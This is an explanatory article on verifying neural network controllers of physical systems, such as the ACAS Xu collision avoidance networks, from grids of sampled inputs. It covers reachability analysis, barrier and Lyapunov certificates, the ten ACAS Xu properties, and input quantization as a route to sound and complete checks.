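# Verifying neural network controllers of physical systems from grids of sampled inputs

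## Learned controllers and the gap that sampled data must fill

A controller is a function that turns measurements of a physical system into commands. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote this function by hand as a formula, a set of rules or a table. In a learned controller, the function is a neural network whose parameters come from training on data. Researchers have trained such networks to steer self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft, where a wrong command can kill people. Researchers therefore want to verify these controllers, which means proving mathematically that the system can never enter a dangerous state.

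A proof of this kind needs an exact statement of what must hold in every situation the system can meet. Learned controllers rarely come with such a statement. Their developers usually have sampled data instead: a table of correct decisions on a grid of situations, the network's outputs at chosen inputs, or recordings of the machine in motion. The samples are finite, but there are infinitely many situations between them, and verification methods differ a good deal in how they handle those situations.

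### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system that the controller acts on. Its state x is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. The state changes according to a differential equation, x′ = f(x, u), where x′ is the state's rate of change, u is the controller's command, and f describes the physics. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each command changes the state, which the controller then uses to compute the next command.

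*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) models a digital controller as a program that runs once every T seconds. At the start of each period, a sampler measures the state and the network computes a command from the measurement. A zero-order hold keeps that command constant until the next one replaces it, while the plant keeps moving.

Models differ in when a command takes effect and in how the state changes over a step. Clavière and colleagues let the computation take up to a full period, so a command takes effect one period after the measurement it is based on. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) applies each command at once. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the differential equation with one jump per step, from state x to x + (F(x)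 + B·u(x) + ε)·δ, where F is the plant's own motion, B maps the command u(x) to its effect on the state, ε is a bounded disturbance and δ is the length of the step. The timing of commands can matter a great deal. At the speeds in Clavière and colleagues' example, 700 and 600 feet per second, two aircraft flying head-on close by 1,300 feet in a one-second period, and the collision circle has a radius of 500 feet.

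The loop is also why checking commands one at a time is not enough. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast for braking to help. The car has not hit anything yet, but no available command can prevent the crash, and the command that made it unavoidable came several steps earlier. An open-loop property constrains a single evaluation of the network without reference to the plant's motion, so proving one does not rule out this kind of failure.

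### Reachable sets, bounds and slopes

Suppose a car starts between 0 and 1 metre along a lane and holds a steady speed between 10 and 12 metres per second. Its reachable set is the set of all states it can enter from those starting conditions. During the first second, the positions it can reach range from 0 to 13 metres.

Nobody can list every state that a real closed loop can reach. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes reachability analysis as a practical substitute for checking every behaviour, which is infeasible when a system has infinitely many states. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable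 ones. For the car, the range from 0 to 15 metres is a valid over-approximation for the first second, so the car provably cannot hit an obstacle at 20 metres in that time.

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Working with the range from 0 to 15 metres is sound, but simulating a hundred starts and taking the furthest position seen, say 12.8 metres, is not. The second method would declare the car safe with an obstacle at 12.9 metres, even though the car could still hit it.

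A complete method always settles the question, with either a proof or a real counterexample. If the obstacle stands at 14 metres, the range from 0 to 15 metres provides neither, because it overlaps the obstacle even though the car cannot get there in time. Kresse and colleagues likewise stress that, under their definition, failure to certify a controller does not make it unsafe. The usual remedy is to split the starting conditions into smaller ranges and bound each one separately, until every range is proved safe or one yields an actual collision. Akinwande and colleagues describe how verifiers of isolated networks recover completeness this way, and extend the procedure to the closed loop.

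The Lipschitz constant of a function is an upper bound L on how fast its output can change per unit change of input, so that |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for any two inputs. For example, if a steering controller's command changes by at most 2 degrees per metre of sideways offset, it can be tested at offsets half a metre apart. Every offset in the tested range is then within 0.25 metres of a tested one, so every command is within half a degree of a known command. Without L, the tests would put no limit on the commands in between. However, many controllers compute a score for each possible action and pick the action with the best score. The chosen action can then jump from left to right even when the scores change gradually.

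A certificate function can be used to prove safety or stability without computing the reachable set. A barrier function, for example, is at or below zero on all starting states, above zero on all unsafe states, and never increases as the system moves, so no trajectory can go from a starting state to an unsafe one. Lyapunov functions are used in a similar way to prove stability. The inequalities that define these functions have to hold at every state, but sampling checks them at only some states.

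### Why the specification is missing

A specification states the required behaviour for every permitted input. Aviation engineers have long written such specifications. Under ARP4754A, a development standard for aircraft systems, they start from requirements on the whole system, such as a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour. They refine these step by step until each component, or item, has its own correct and comprehensive specification. Another standard, DO-178C, prescribes activities to show that a software item behaves exactly as specified.

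Clavière and colleagues argue that both parts of this process fail for neural networks. Most of the time nobody can write the item-level specification. The network's expected behaviour is given by example data, which fix the answer at each example and leave every other input open. They call this a "pointwise, non-comprehensive" specification. Even if someone did write a complete specification, training would not guarantee that the network met it. A proof that the network behaves exactly as expected may therefore be unobtainable because the network does not behave that way.

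In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe the same difficulty. Learned behaviour comes from training rather than from "shall" statements, and nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement. Coverage testing, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, is also less useful because a single test case can reach 100% coverage of a network.

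Their account of what regulators want suggests that examples are already replacing part of the specification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would measure a model's precision against the "expected output specified in the modeling data", and expects that data to cover the domain of valid inputs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on how well a model's performance generalises to inputs outside the data.

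These expectations are not yet final rules. ED-324, the joint European and American standard for machine learning in aircraft, is still a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, according to *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected it in mid-2026, and report that its first release will leave out the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B. EASA published its first AI proposal in November 2025. In September 2026 the agency had not yet responded to public comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, was to follow.

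### ACAS Xu, the running example

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu) is the field's best-known test case. Once a second, it takes in the states of its own aircraft (the ownship) and a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Clear of conflict means the aircraft doesn't need to do anything, a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3.0 degrees per second.

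The advisory depends on seven inputs. A lookup table stores the decision logic for a grid of input values, and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of values along each axis.

| Input | Meaning | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | 10 |
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 41 |
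| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | 39 |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading | 39 |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 12 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 12 |
| a_prev | previous advisory | 5 (a separate table for each) |

For each previous advisory the grid therefore holds

10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840

states, or nearly 90 million, and the five tables together hold about 449 million. Each of those states is a grid point. A cell is the whole region of inputs around or between grid points, and the cells here are not small. If the 39 values of θ were evenly spaced, neighbours would be a little over nine degrees apart. At a distance of 10,000 feet that is an arc of some 1,600 feet, more than three times the 500 feet of horizontal separation below which Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype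 is Unsafe*, count a near mid-air collision.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain how the table was made in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The table's designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They solved the model by dynamic programming, which calculates the long-run value of each action from the values of the states it leads to. The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180, to over 2 gigabytes. The smaller version had 120 million grid points with five scores at each. Its grid was smaller than the one Boniol and colleagues describe, so figures from the two papers are not interchangeable. It was still too big for older certified avionics, which Julian and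 colleagues say would need a table under 120 megabytes.

In flight the measured state almost never falls on a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one. It issues the advisory a with the highest stored score Q(s, a) in that state s. (Some later papers store costs instead, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest cost.) Sensors are imperfect, so in practice the system works with several possible states sᵢ, each with a weight b(sᵢ), and issues the advisory with the largest weighted sum Σ b(sᵢ)·Q(sᵢ, a). A compressed version of the table therefore has to preserve the scores as well as the highest-scoring advisory in each state.

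Julian and colleagues first trained one large network to do this. When trained with ordinary squared error, the network gave accurate scores but often ranked the runner-up above the best advisory, because the two scores tend to be close. They therefore penalised the network more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high. The finished network occupied 2.4 megabytes. Its choice of advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of all grid points, or roughly 2.4 million. This is an example of Clavière and colleagues' second difficulty, because the network still got some answers wrong after training even though all the right answers were available.

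The large network also took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues solved this by dividing the data by nine values of τ and five previous advisories and training a separate small network on each of the 45 parts. Only one network runs at a time, on the remaining five inputs, which makes the system about 3% faster than the table. The 45 networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) each have six hidden layers and 300 hidden nodes, and together they need less than 3 megabytes. The networks were an early prototype, and Boniol and colleagues describe the tables as the logic used in operation, but much of the verification literature is about the networks.

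### What the samples stand in for

Samples can take the place of a specification of the network's required behaviour. Each sample then pairs a situation with the correct decision for it. The ACAS Xu table is an unusually good source of such samples because it has an entry for every grid point and no measurement noise, but it does not settle the correct decision between grid points. Taking the nearest entry is a convention of the lookup, and Julian and colleagues say that their network interpolates better than that in some simulated encounters. A network that departs from the nearest entry in the middle of a cell is therefore not necessarily wrong.

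Samples can also replace the model of the plant. Each sample typically records a state of the physical system, the command given and the state that followed. In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note that accurate models are often unavailable, and that the models that exist tend to be too simple to be complete or too complex to be useful. Indirect methods fit a model to the recordings and then analyse it, so their conclusions depend on how well the model fits. Direct methods draw conclusions from the recordings themselves, so researchers must show that a finite record supports claims about motion nobody recorded. Work on ACAS Xu mostly avoids this problem by describing the plant with equations, but these idealise it. Bak and Tran, for example, assume perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed,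 and an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

The remaining use of samples is to make up for not knowing how the network behaves between tested inputs. Here the samples are the network's own outputs, and each takes one run of the network and carries no noise. Katz and colleagues show a map of the advisories for a head-on encounter, but warn that it comes from a finite set of inputs and that other inputs may produce a wrong advisory. They judge the 1.5 million simulated encounters of earlier testing insufficient for the same reason. Unlike an unknown plant, the network has known weights, so an analyst can reason about its layers directly and cover infinitely many inputs at once. However, Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so the worst cases are very slow with any known method.

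Filling one of these gaps does not fill the others. Proving that a network agrees with the table throughout every cell would not show whether following the table keeps aircraft apart, and a perfect model of the aircraft would not show what the network outputs at an untested input.

Five views compete on how samples may stand in for a full specification:

- The controller should round every measurement to a grid point before the network runs, so that the inputs someone can test are the only inputs the network ever receives.
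- The decision table is itself the specification, and any replacement for it should reproduce its entries.
- Only whole regions of states, carried through both controller and plant as in the reachability analysis of Clavière and colleagues, can prove safety.
- Samples become a proof once a Lipschitz constant limits how much can change between them.
- A measured probability is enough, provided that the samples support a firm upper limit on the violation probability, the chance that a new sample from the same distribution breaks the property or falls outside the estimated set.

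## Which systems are checked and what is required of them

Researchers have tried these five views on a fairly small set of systems: aircraft collision avoidance and taxiing, lane following, racing cars, drones, railway power supply and a few textbook control problems. These systems differ in what can be sampled and in what "safe" means, and both affect how much a finite set of samples can prove.

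### Aircraft

For ACAS Xu, the samples are the entries of the decision table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses two simplified, open-source counterparts of the aircraft systems: HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which removes two of the seven inputs. Its table is small enough that a computer can run the network on every entry. The state spaces of the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger.

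Most work on ACAS Xu examines the networks separately from the aircraft. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues proposed a closed-loop extension of the benchmark, in which each advisory changes the encounter and therefore the network's next input.

Boeing trained a collision avoidance network with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes and needs no table of correct decisions. The engineers who checked the network therefore had to write down the expected behaviours themselves. Cofer (2023), who did this work with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev, reports that the ownship always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, as expected. Unexpectedly, it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The team found both results with Marabou, a program that proves or refutes statements about a network's outputs.

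In camera-guided taxiing, the network receives images instead of a few measured numbers. The aircraft's state consists of only two numbers, its sideways distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, which change according to

p′ = v sin θ and θ′ = (v/L) tan φ,

where v is a speed of 5 metres per second, L is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and φ is the steering angle. A network estimates p and θ from the image, and a simple rule then sets φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

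Nobody can write down the set of images that a wing-mounted camera might take. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, therefore follow earlier work and replace the camera with a generative network. It produces an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image from p, θ and two extra numbers that represent variation in the scene. The generator and controller together form one network with low-dimensional inputs, which existing verifiers can handle. The resulting proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and the real camera may take others.

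### Vehicles, drones, textbook problems and railways

When there is no table of correct decisions, the samples are usually trajectories, which are step-by-step recordings of the system in motion. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) treat the system as unknown and learn a model of it from simulated trajectories. They use 1,000 trajectories to measure the model's error and 2,000 new ones to assess safety.

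Their simplest system is cartpole, a textbook problem in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. The pole must stay within 0.2 radians of vertical, and the cart within 2.4 metres of the centre. The other systems include lane following and two drones, one moving in a vertical plane and one in three dimensions. Both drone controllers also read the direction and distance of the goal and of the nearest obstacle, so they have more inputs than the drone has state variables.

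*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the equations of motion are known and that only perception is uncertain. It checks mountain car, a textbook problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a hallway corner using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The samples are errors in the network's estimates along 4,000 trajectories for each system. The team trained the racing car's perception network on almost three million lidar scans generated from a grid of positions and headings in the hallway.

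*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (Liu, Zheng and Lu, 2026) studies electric railways in which several substations feed the same overhead line. After a short circuit, the substations have to return to their normal phase angles, or large currents circulate between them and may interrupt the supply. A conventional rule controls the substations, and the neural network is a Lyapunov function that helps prove stability. The control algorithms ran on physical signal processors, while an emulator reproduced the converters and the overhead line in real time. The taxiing, lane-following and drone results, by contrast, come from simulated systems.

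| System | Numbers in the state | Neural network | What is sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7, of which each network reads 5 | 6 hidden layers of 50 nodes | Table entries |
| Taxiing aircraft | 2 | Reads 8-by-16-pixel images | Generated images |
| Lane following | 3 | 2 hidden layers of 12 nodes | Trajectories |
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 12 nodes | Trajectories |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 (controller reads 12 numbers) | 3 hidden layers of 256 nodes | Trajectories |
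| Drone in three dimensions | 12 (controller reads 20 numbers) | 3 hidden layers of 256 nodes | Trajectories |
| Mountain car | 2 | Controller with 2 hidden layers of 16 nodes, plus an image network | Perception errors |
| Racing car | 4 | Lidar perception network; a fixed rule steers | Perception errors |
| Railway power supply | 3 to 5 | Lyapunov function; a fixed rule controls | Trajectories and mesh points |

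### Requirements on a single decision

The simplest requirements are open-loop properties, which have the form

for all x: P(x) ⇒ R(N(x)),

where N(x) is the network's output for input x, P picks out the inputs that matter, and R is the condition that the output must meet.

The standard examples are the ten ACAS Xu properties of Katz and colleagues. They express the general expectations that the network should not advise unnecessary turns, that its advisories should be consistent within a region, and that it should not advise strong turns when τ is large. In the table below, distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. Angles are measured counter-clockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. The best advisory has the lowest score, and COC stands for clear of conflict.

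| No. | Inputs covered (P) | Required output (R) | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 timed out |
| 2 | As in property 1 | COC is not the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 |
| 3 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC is not the best advisory | 42 | Proved |
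| 4 | ρ and θ as in property 3; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC is not the best advisory | 42 | Proved |
| 5 | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | Strong right is best | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; θ at least 0.7 to either side; ψ as in property 5; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC is best | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; any θ and ψ; speeds as in property 6 | Neither strong turn is best | 1 | Timed out |
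| 8 | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | Weak left or COC is best | 1 | False |
| 9 | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | Strong left is best | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC is best | 1 | Proved |

The proofs by Katz and colleagues come with a small caveat, because their verifier, Reluplex, uses floating-point arithmetic, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

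Property 9 has to be stated exactly because later papers paraphrase it inconsistently. It applies to the network for a previous advisory of weak right and a τ of 5 seconds. The intruder is between 2,000 and 7,000 feet away, 8 to 23 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Both aircraft fly at 150 feet per second or less. The ownship has been turning towards the intruder's side, and the network must now advise a strong left turn.

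The scoring convention is one source of confusion. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) tests the same ten properties but describes the advised action as the output with the highest value. The appendix of Katz and colleagues requires the score for strong left to be minimal. A reader who combined the two would conclude that strong left must be the network's last choice.

The properties also cover very different amounts of the input space. Property 7 covers every angle and almost every distance, and the verifier timed out on it. Property 9 covers a range of headings only 0.01 radians wide, just over half a degree. If the table's 39 headings were evenly spaced, that range would be about a sixteenth of the gap between neighbouring headings. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give dangerous advice in most encounters.

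A failed property does not always mean that the network is wrong. Property 2 failed on 35 networks because they tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable. Property 8 also failed, but the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, so they planned to retrain the network.

Local robustness starts from a sample. Given a tested input x₀, it requires that small changes leave the decision alone:

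for all x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ best(N(x)) = best(N(x₀)).

Here best(·) is the advisory with the best score, and the condition on the left means that no single input differs from its value in x₀ by more than δ. Katz and colleagues tried five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network, with δ between 0.01 and 0.1. At two points they found a change of advisory within 0.05 but proved that there was none within 0.025. At the other three, the advisory stayed the same everywhere within 0.1. Robustness does not show that the advisory is correct, because a network that is robust but wrong at x₀ gives the same wrong advisory throughout the neighbourhood.

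A global version drops the fixed point x₀ and requires any two inputs within δ of each other to receive scores that differ by at most some ε. This is closer to a Lipschitz bound, but the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once, and Katz and colleagues were able to check it only for small networks.

Agreement with a table uses the samples as the standard of correctness:

for all grid points g: best(N(g)) = T(g),

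where T(g) is the table's advisory at g. Christensen and colleagues check this at every grid point of HCAS and VCAS, and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. A stricter form covers whole cells:

for all cells c and all x in c: best(N(x)) ∈ T(c),

where T(c) is the set of advisories that count as consistent with the table in that cell. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier ACAS Xu study that checked this form on 304,000 three-dimensional boxes, with τ fixed at zero and the two speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second. The stricter form covers the inputs between grid points, but someone has to decide which advisories belong in T(c).

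### Requirements on motion over time

The remaining forms involve the plant. Write x_t for the state after t steps, X₀ for the set of starting states and U for the set of unsafe states. Avoidance over a time horizon T is then

for all x₀ ∈ X₀ and all t ≤ T: x_t ∉ U.

In the lane-following problem of Ma and colleagues, the car starts within 0.35 metres of the lane's centre and 22.5 degrees of its direction, at a speed between 2.4 and 3.6 metres per second. It is unsafe if it is more than 0.7 metres from the centre or more than 45 degrees from the lane's direction. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a guarantee over 50 steps covers only the first 2.5 seconds of driving. Ma and colleagues require less than the formula does, because the whole trajectory only has to be safe with probability at least 1 − ζ, for a chosen tolerance ζ.

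A controller can satisfy avoidance by doing nothing. Two of the rival training methods that Ma and colleagues tested produced drones that verified as safe over long horizons mainly because they stayed where they were. Reach-while-avoid rules this out by adding a goal region G:

for all x₀ ∈ X₀ there is a T such that x_T ∈ G, and x_t ∉ U for all t ≤ T.

For the drone moving in a vertical plane, this would mean getting within 0.3 metres of a target at the far end of the area without hitting an obstacle, leaving the area or tilting more than 60 degrees. Ma and colleagues prove only the avoidance part. They use the training reward to encourage the drone to reach the target, but this does not guarantee that it arrives.

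*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes a way to verify that a controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states on the way. It expresses this reach-while-avoid requirement as constraints over regions of the state space, which Marabou can check. One large query could take unreasonably long, so the procedure divides the space into equal parts and checks each one. It adds any counterexamples to the training data with extra weight, then repeats training and checking until Marabou finds no more.

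Barrier functions replace the horizon with an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. If x⁺ is the state one step after x, the conditions on a barrier function B are

B(x) ≤ η for x ∈ X₀, B(x) > η for x ∈ U, and B(x⁺) ≤ B(x) for all x,

where η is a fixed level. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a controller reduces the car's distance from the lane centre by a tenth at every step. With B(x) = x², the starting states have values up to 0.35² = 0.1225, the unsafe states have values above 0.7² = 0.49, and B shrinks at every step. Any η from 0.1225 to 0.49 therefore proves that the car stays in its lane forever. The conditions link each state only to the next one, so recordings of single steps can serve as samples.

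Samari and colleagues point out that a system can be safe even if no barrier function meets the requirement never to increase. They describe a looser version that allows small increases on up to k − 1 steps, provided that B is no higher after any k consecutive steps than it was before them. For systems with random disturbances, the function must not increase on average, which gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

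Stability means that the system returns to its normal operating point after a disturbance. Put that point at x = 0. A Lyapunov function V then has to satisfy

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, and ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0,

where f(x) is the plant's rate of change with its controller running, and the last expression is the rate at which V changes along the motion. In the railway system, x lists how far each substation's phase angle is from its normal value. One short circuit in the three-substation tests of Liu and colleagues pushed the angles to −0.18, 0.64 and −0.97 radians. This point lay inside the region from which their Lyapunov function predicted recovery, and the angles did return to normal. The test confirms the prediction for a single starting point. For the rest of the region, the inequalities themselves have to hold.

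Temporal logic can express more complicated requirements with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Reach-while-avoid becomes

(not unsafe) until goal.

A patrolling drone that must avoid obstacles and keep returning to its charger could have the requirement

always (not obstacle) and always eventually (at charger).

The second half requires infinitely many visits to the charger, so no finite recording can confirm or refute it. Samari and colleagues explain that ordinary barrier functions are also poorly suited to this requirement, because they compare a state only with its immediate successor. Closure certificates, a more recent extension, are functions of pairs of states and can describe which states are reachable over many steps.

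### The inputs over which a property must hold

Every formula that begins with "for all x" needs a set from which x is drawn. In the ten ACAS Xu properties, people chose the limits by hand. For many other networks the limits come from data. The usual method is to take the smallest and largest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values between them:

[min x₁, max x₁] × [min x₂, max x₂] × … × [min xₙ, max xₙ].

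This box treats the inputs as independent, which physical measurements rarely are. For example, a network might read altitude and air pressure, with training data from sea level to 40,000 feet. In the standard atmosphere, pressure falls from about 1,013 to 188 hectopascals over that range, but the box also includes sea-level pressure at 40,000 feet. A verifier could therefore report a fault there that no flight can trigger.

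Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a talk by an engineer at Collins Aerospace, argues that this makes the box too conservative. Counterexamples from outside the operational design domain, meaning the conditions that the system is built for, have no value for certification. The talk proposes the convex hull of the data instead, which is the smallest convex set containing every data point:

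{ λ₁x₁ + … + λₘxₘ : every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₘ = 1 },

where x₁ to xₘ are now whole data points. Leading verifiers can handle the hull directly, because linear constraints describe it. Liu says that case studies on industrial-scale aerospace networks demonstrate its effectiveness, but the talk's abstract gives no figures.

In the pressure example, the hull is less than half the size of the box, and it excludes sea-level pressure at 40,000 feet. It still includes some impossible combinations, because pressure falls along a curve and the hull fills the space between that curve and the straight line joining its ends. At 20,000 feet, the hull allows pressures up to about 600 hectopascals, although the standard value is about 466.

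A drawback of the tighter set is that the proof excludes anything outside the hull that can still happen in flight. A small or unrepresentative data set makes such cases more likely. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, raises a related concern about methods that restrict a trained network to the region around its training data. These methods assume that the network is accurate near the data, which is similar to what verification is supposed to prove.

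One remedy is to check the assumption while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a method that records the values at one of the network's inner layers for all the training data and computes a box that contains them. The verifier then proves the property for every set of values in that box, using only the layers that follow. In operation, a monitor raises an alarm whenever the values leave the box. The method suits neural networks that process camera images, because nobody has to describe the set of possible images. However, the proof covers only inputs that pass the monitor, so the system needs a safe response to an alarm.

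For each form of property, the table below lists what samples can supply and what must still be assumed or proved by other means.

| Form of property | What samples supply | What must still be assumed or proved |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output implication | Typical input ranges and examples of good decisions | The ranges cover the situations that matter, the required output is right, and the network complies between samples |
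| Local robustness | The input x₀ at the centre of each neighbourhood | The decision at x₀ is right; inputs outside the neighbourhoods remain unchecked |
| Agreement with a table | The correct decision at every grid point | Following the table is safe, and some rule defines correct decisions between grid points |
| Avoidance over a horizon | Trajectories, or measured errors in a model or in perception | The plant model is sound, or new trajectories come from the same distribution as the old; motion after the horizon remains unchecked |
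| Reach-while-avoid | Trajectories that reach the goal, and counterexamples for retraining | Every other starting state also leads to the goal safely |
| Invariance by a barrier function | Values of the function before and after single steps | The inequalities hold at every state between samples |
| Stability by a Lyapunov function | Values of the function and its rate of change at mesh points | The inequalities hold between mesh points, and the plant model is accurate |
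| Temporal logic formula | Finite recordings or observed transitions | A model or certificate covers behaviour after the recordings end |

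## The view that the controller should read only grid points

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, propose rounding every measurement to a grid point before the network runs. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so an engineer can test all of them.

ACAS Xu already rounds each measurement by using the nearest table entry. Jia and Rinard's controller differs only in using a network to compute the scores.

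### Rounding and the reduced check

Write f for the function that the network computes and q for the rounding step. The rounded controller is

f_q(x) = f(q(x)),

where q(x) always belongs to a finite set S of grid points. Jia and Rinard round each input separately. If the grid values for input i start at bᵢ and lie sᵢ apart, the rule is

qᵢ(xᵢ) = round((xᵢ − bᵢ)/sᵢ)·sᵢ + bᵢ.

qᵢ must map measurements beyond the end of an axis to the last grid value, because S would otherwise be infinite. If the grid values are unevenly spaced, as the distances in ACAS Xu are, qᵢ(xᵢ) is the grid value closest to xᵢ.

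Both rules leave grid points unchanged, so q(g) = g for every entry g of the table. Because training uses only table entries, rounding does not affect it, and engineers can add rounding to a finished network.

An open-loop property of the rounded controller has the form

for all x: P(x) ⇒ R(f_q(x)),

with P and R as in the table of ACAS Xu properties. Jia and Rinard replace it with a check over a finite set:

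for all g ∈ S_P: R(f(g)), where S_P = {q(x) : P(x)}.

S_P contains every grid point that some permitted input rounds to.

The two statements are equivalent. Suppose the check passes, and take any input x that satisfies P. By definition, q(x) is in S_P, so the rounded controller's output at x, f(q(x)), meets R. The method is therefore sound. Now suppose the check fails at some g in S_P. By definition, some permitted input x has q(x) = g. The rounded controller's output at x is then f(g), which violates R, so x is a real counterexample. Since S_P is finite, the check always ends in one of these two ways, so the method is also complete.

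The proof uses no facts about the network's layers. Bak and Tran count this among the method's main attractions, because the method only requires running the network and so works for any size, architecture or type of layer. An engineer can also evaluate the network on the whole grid once, keep the outputs, and check each property against them.

Rounding the inputs to grid points makes the list of possible inputs short enough to check one by one. Without rounding, the list is still finite, because a computer stores each measurement in a fixed number of bits, but five 32-bit numbers allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸.

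### A worked example with two inputs

Suppose a network decides whether a car brakes. It reads the distance d to an obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and computes the score

f(d, v) = v/10 − t(d), with t(d) = ReLU(d − 12) − 2·ReLU(d − 15) + ReLU(d − 18).

ReLU(z), the standard building block of such networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The car brakes if the score is above zero. The term t, a fault left over from training, is zero at most distances, but between 12 and 18 metres it rises to 3 and falls back to zero.

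The car must brake whenever d is between 10 and 26 and v is between 10 and 20. The grid has distances of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres and speeds of 0, 10 and 20 metres per second. Permitted distances round to 10, 20 or 30, and permitted speeds to 10 or 20, so S_P has six points:

| | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v = 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All six scores are positive, which proves that the rounded controller brakes wherever it must. The two points at d = 30 lie outside the permitted region, but the check has to include them because a distance of 26 metres rounds to 30.

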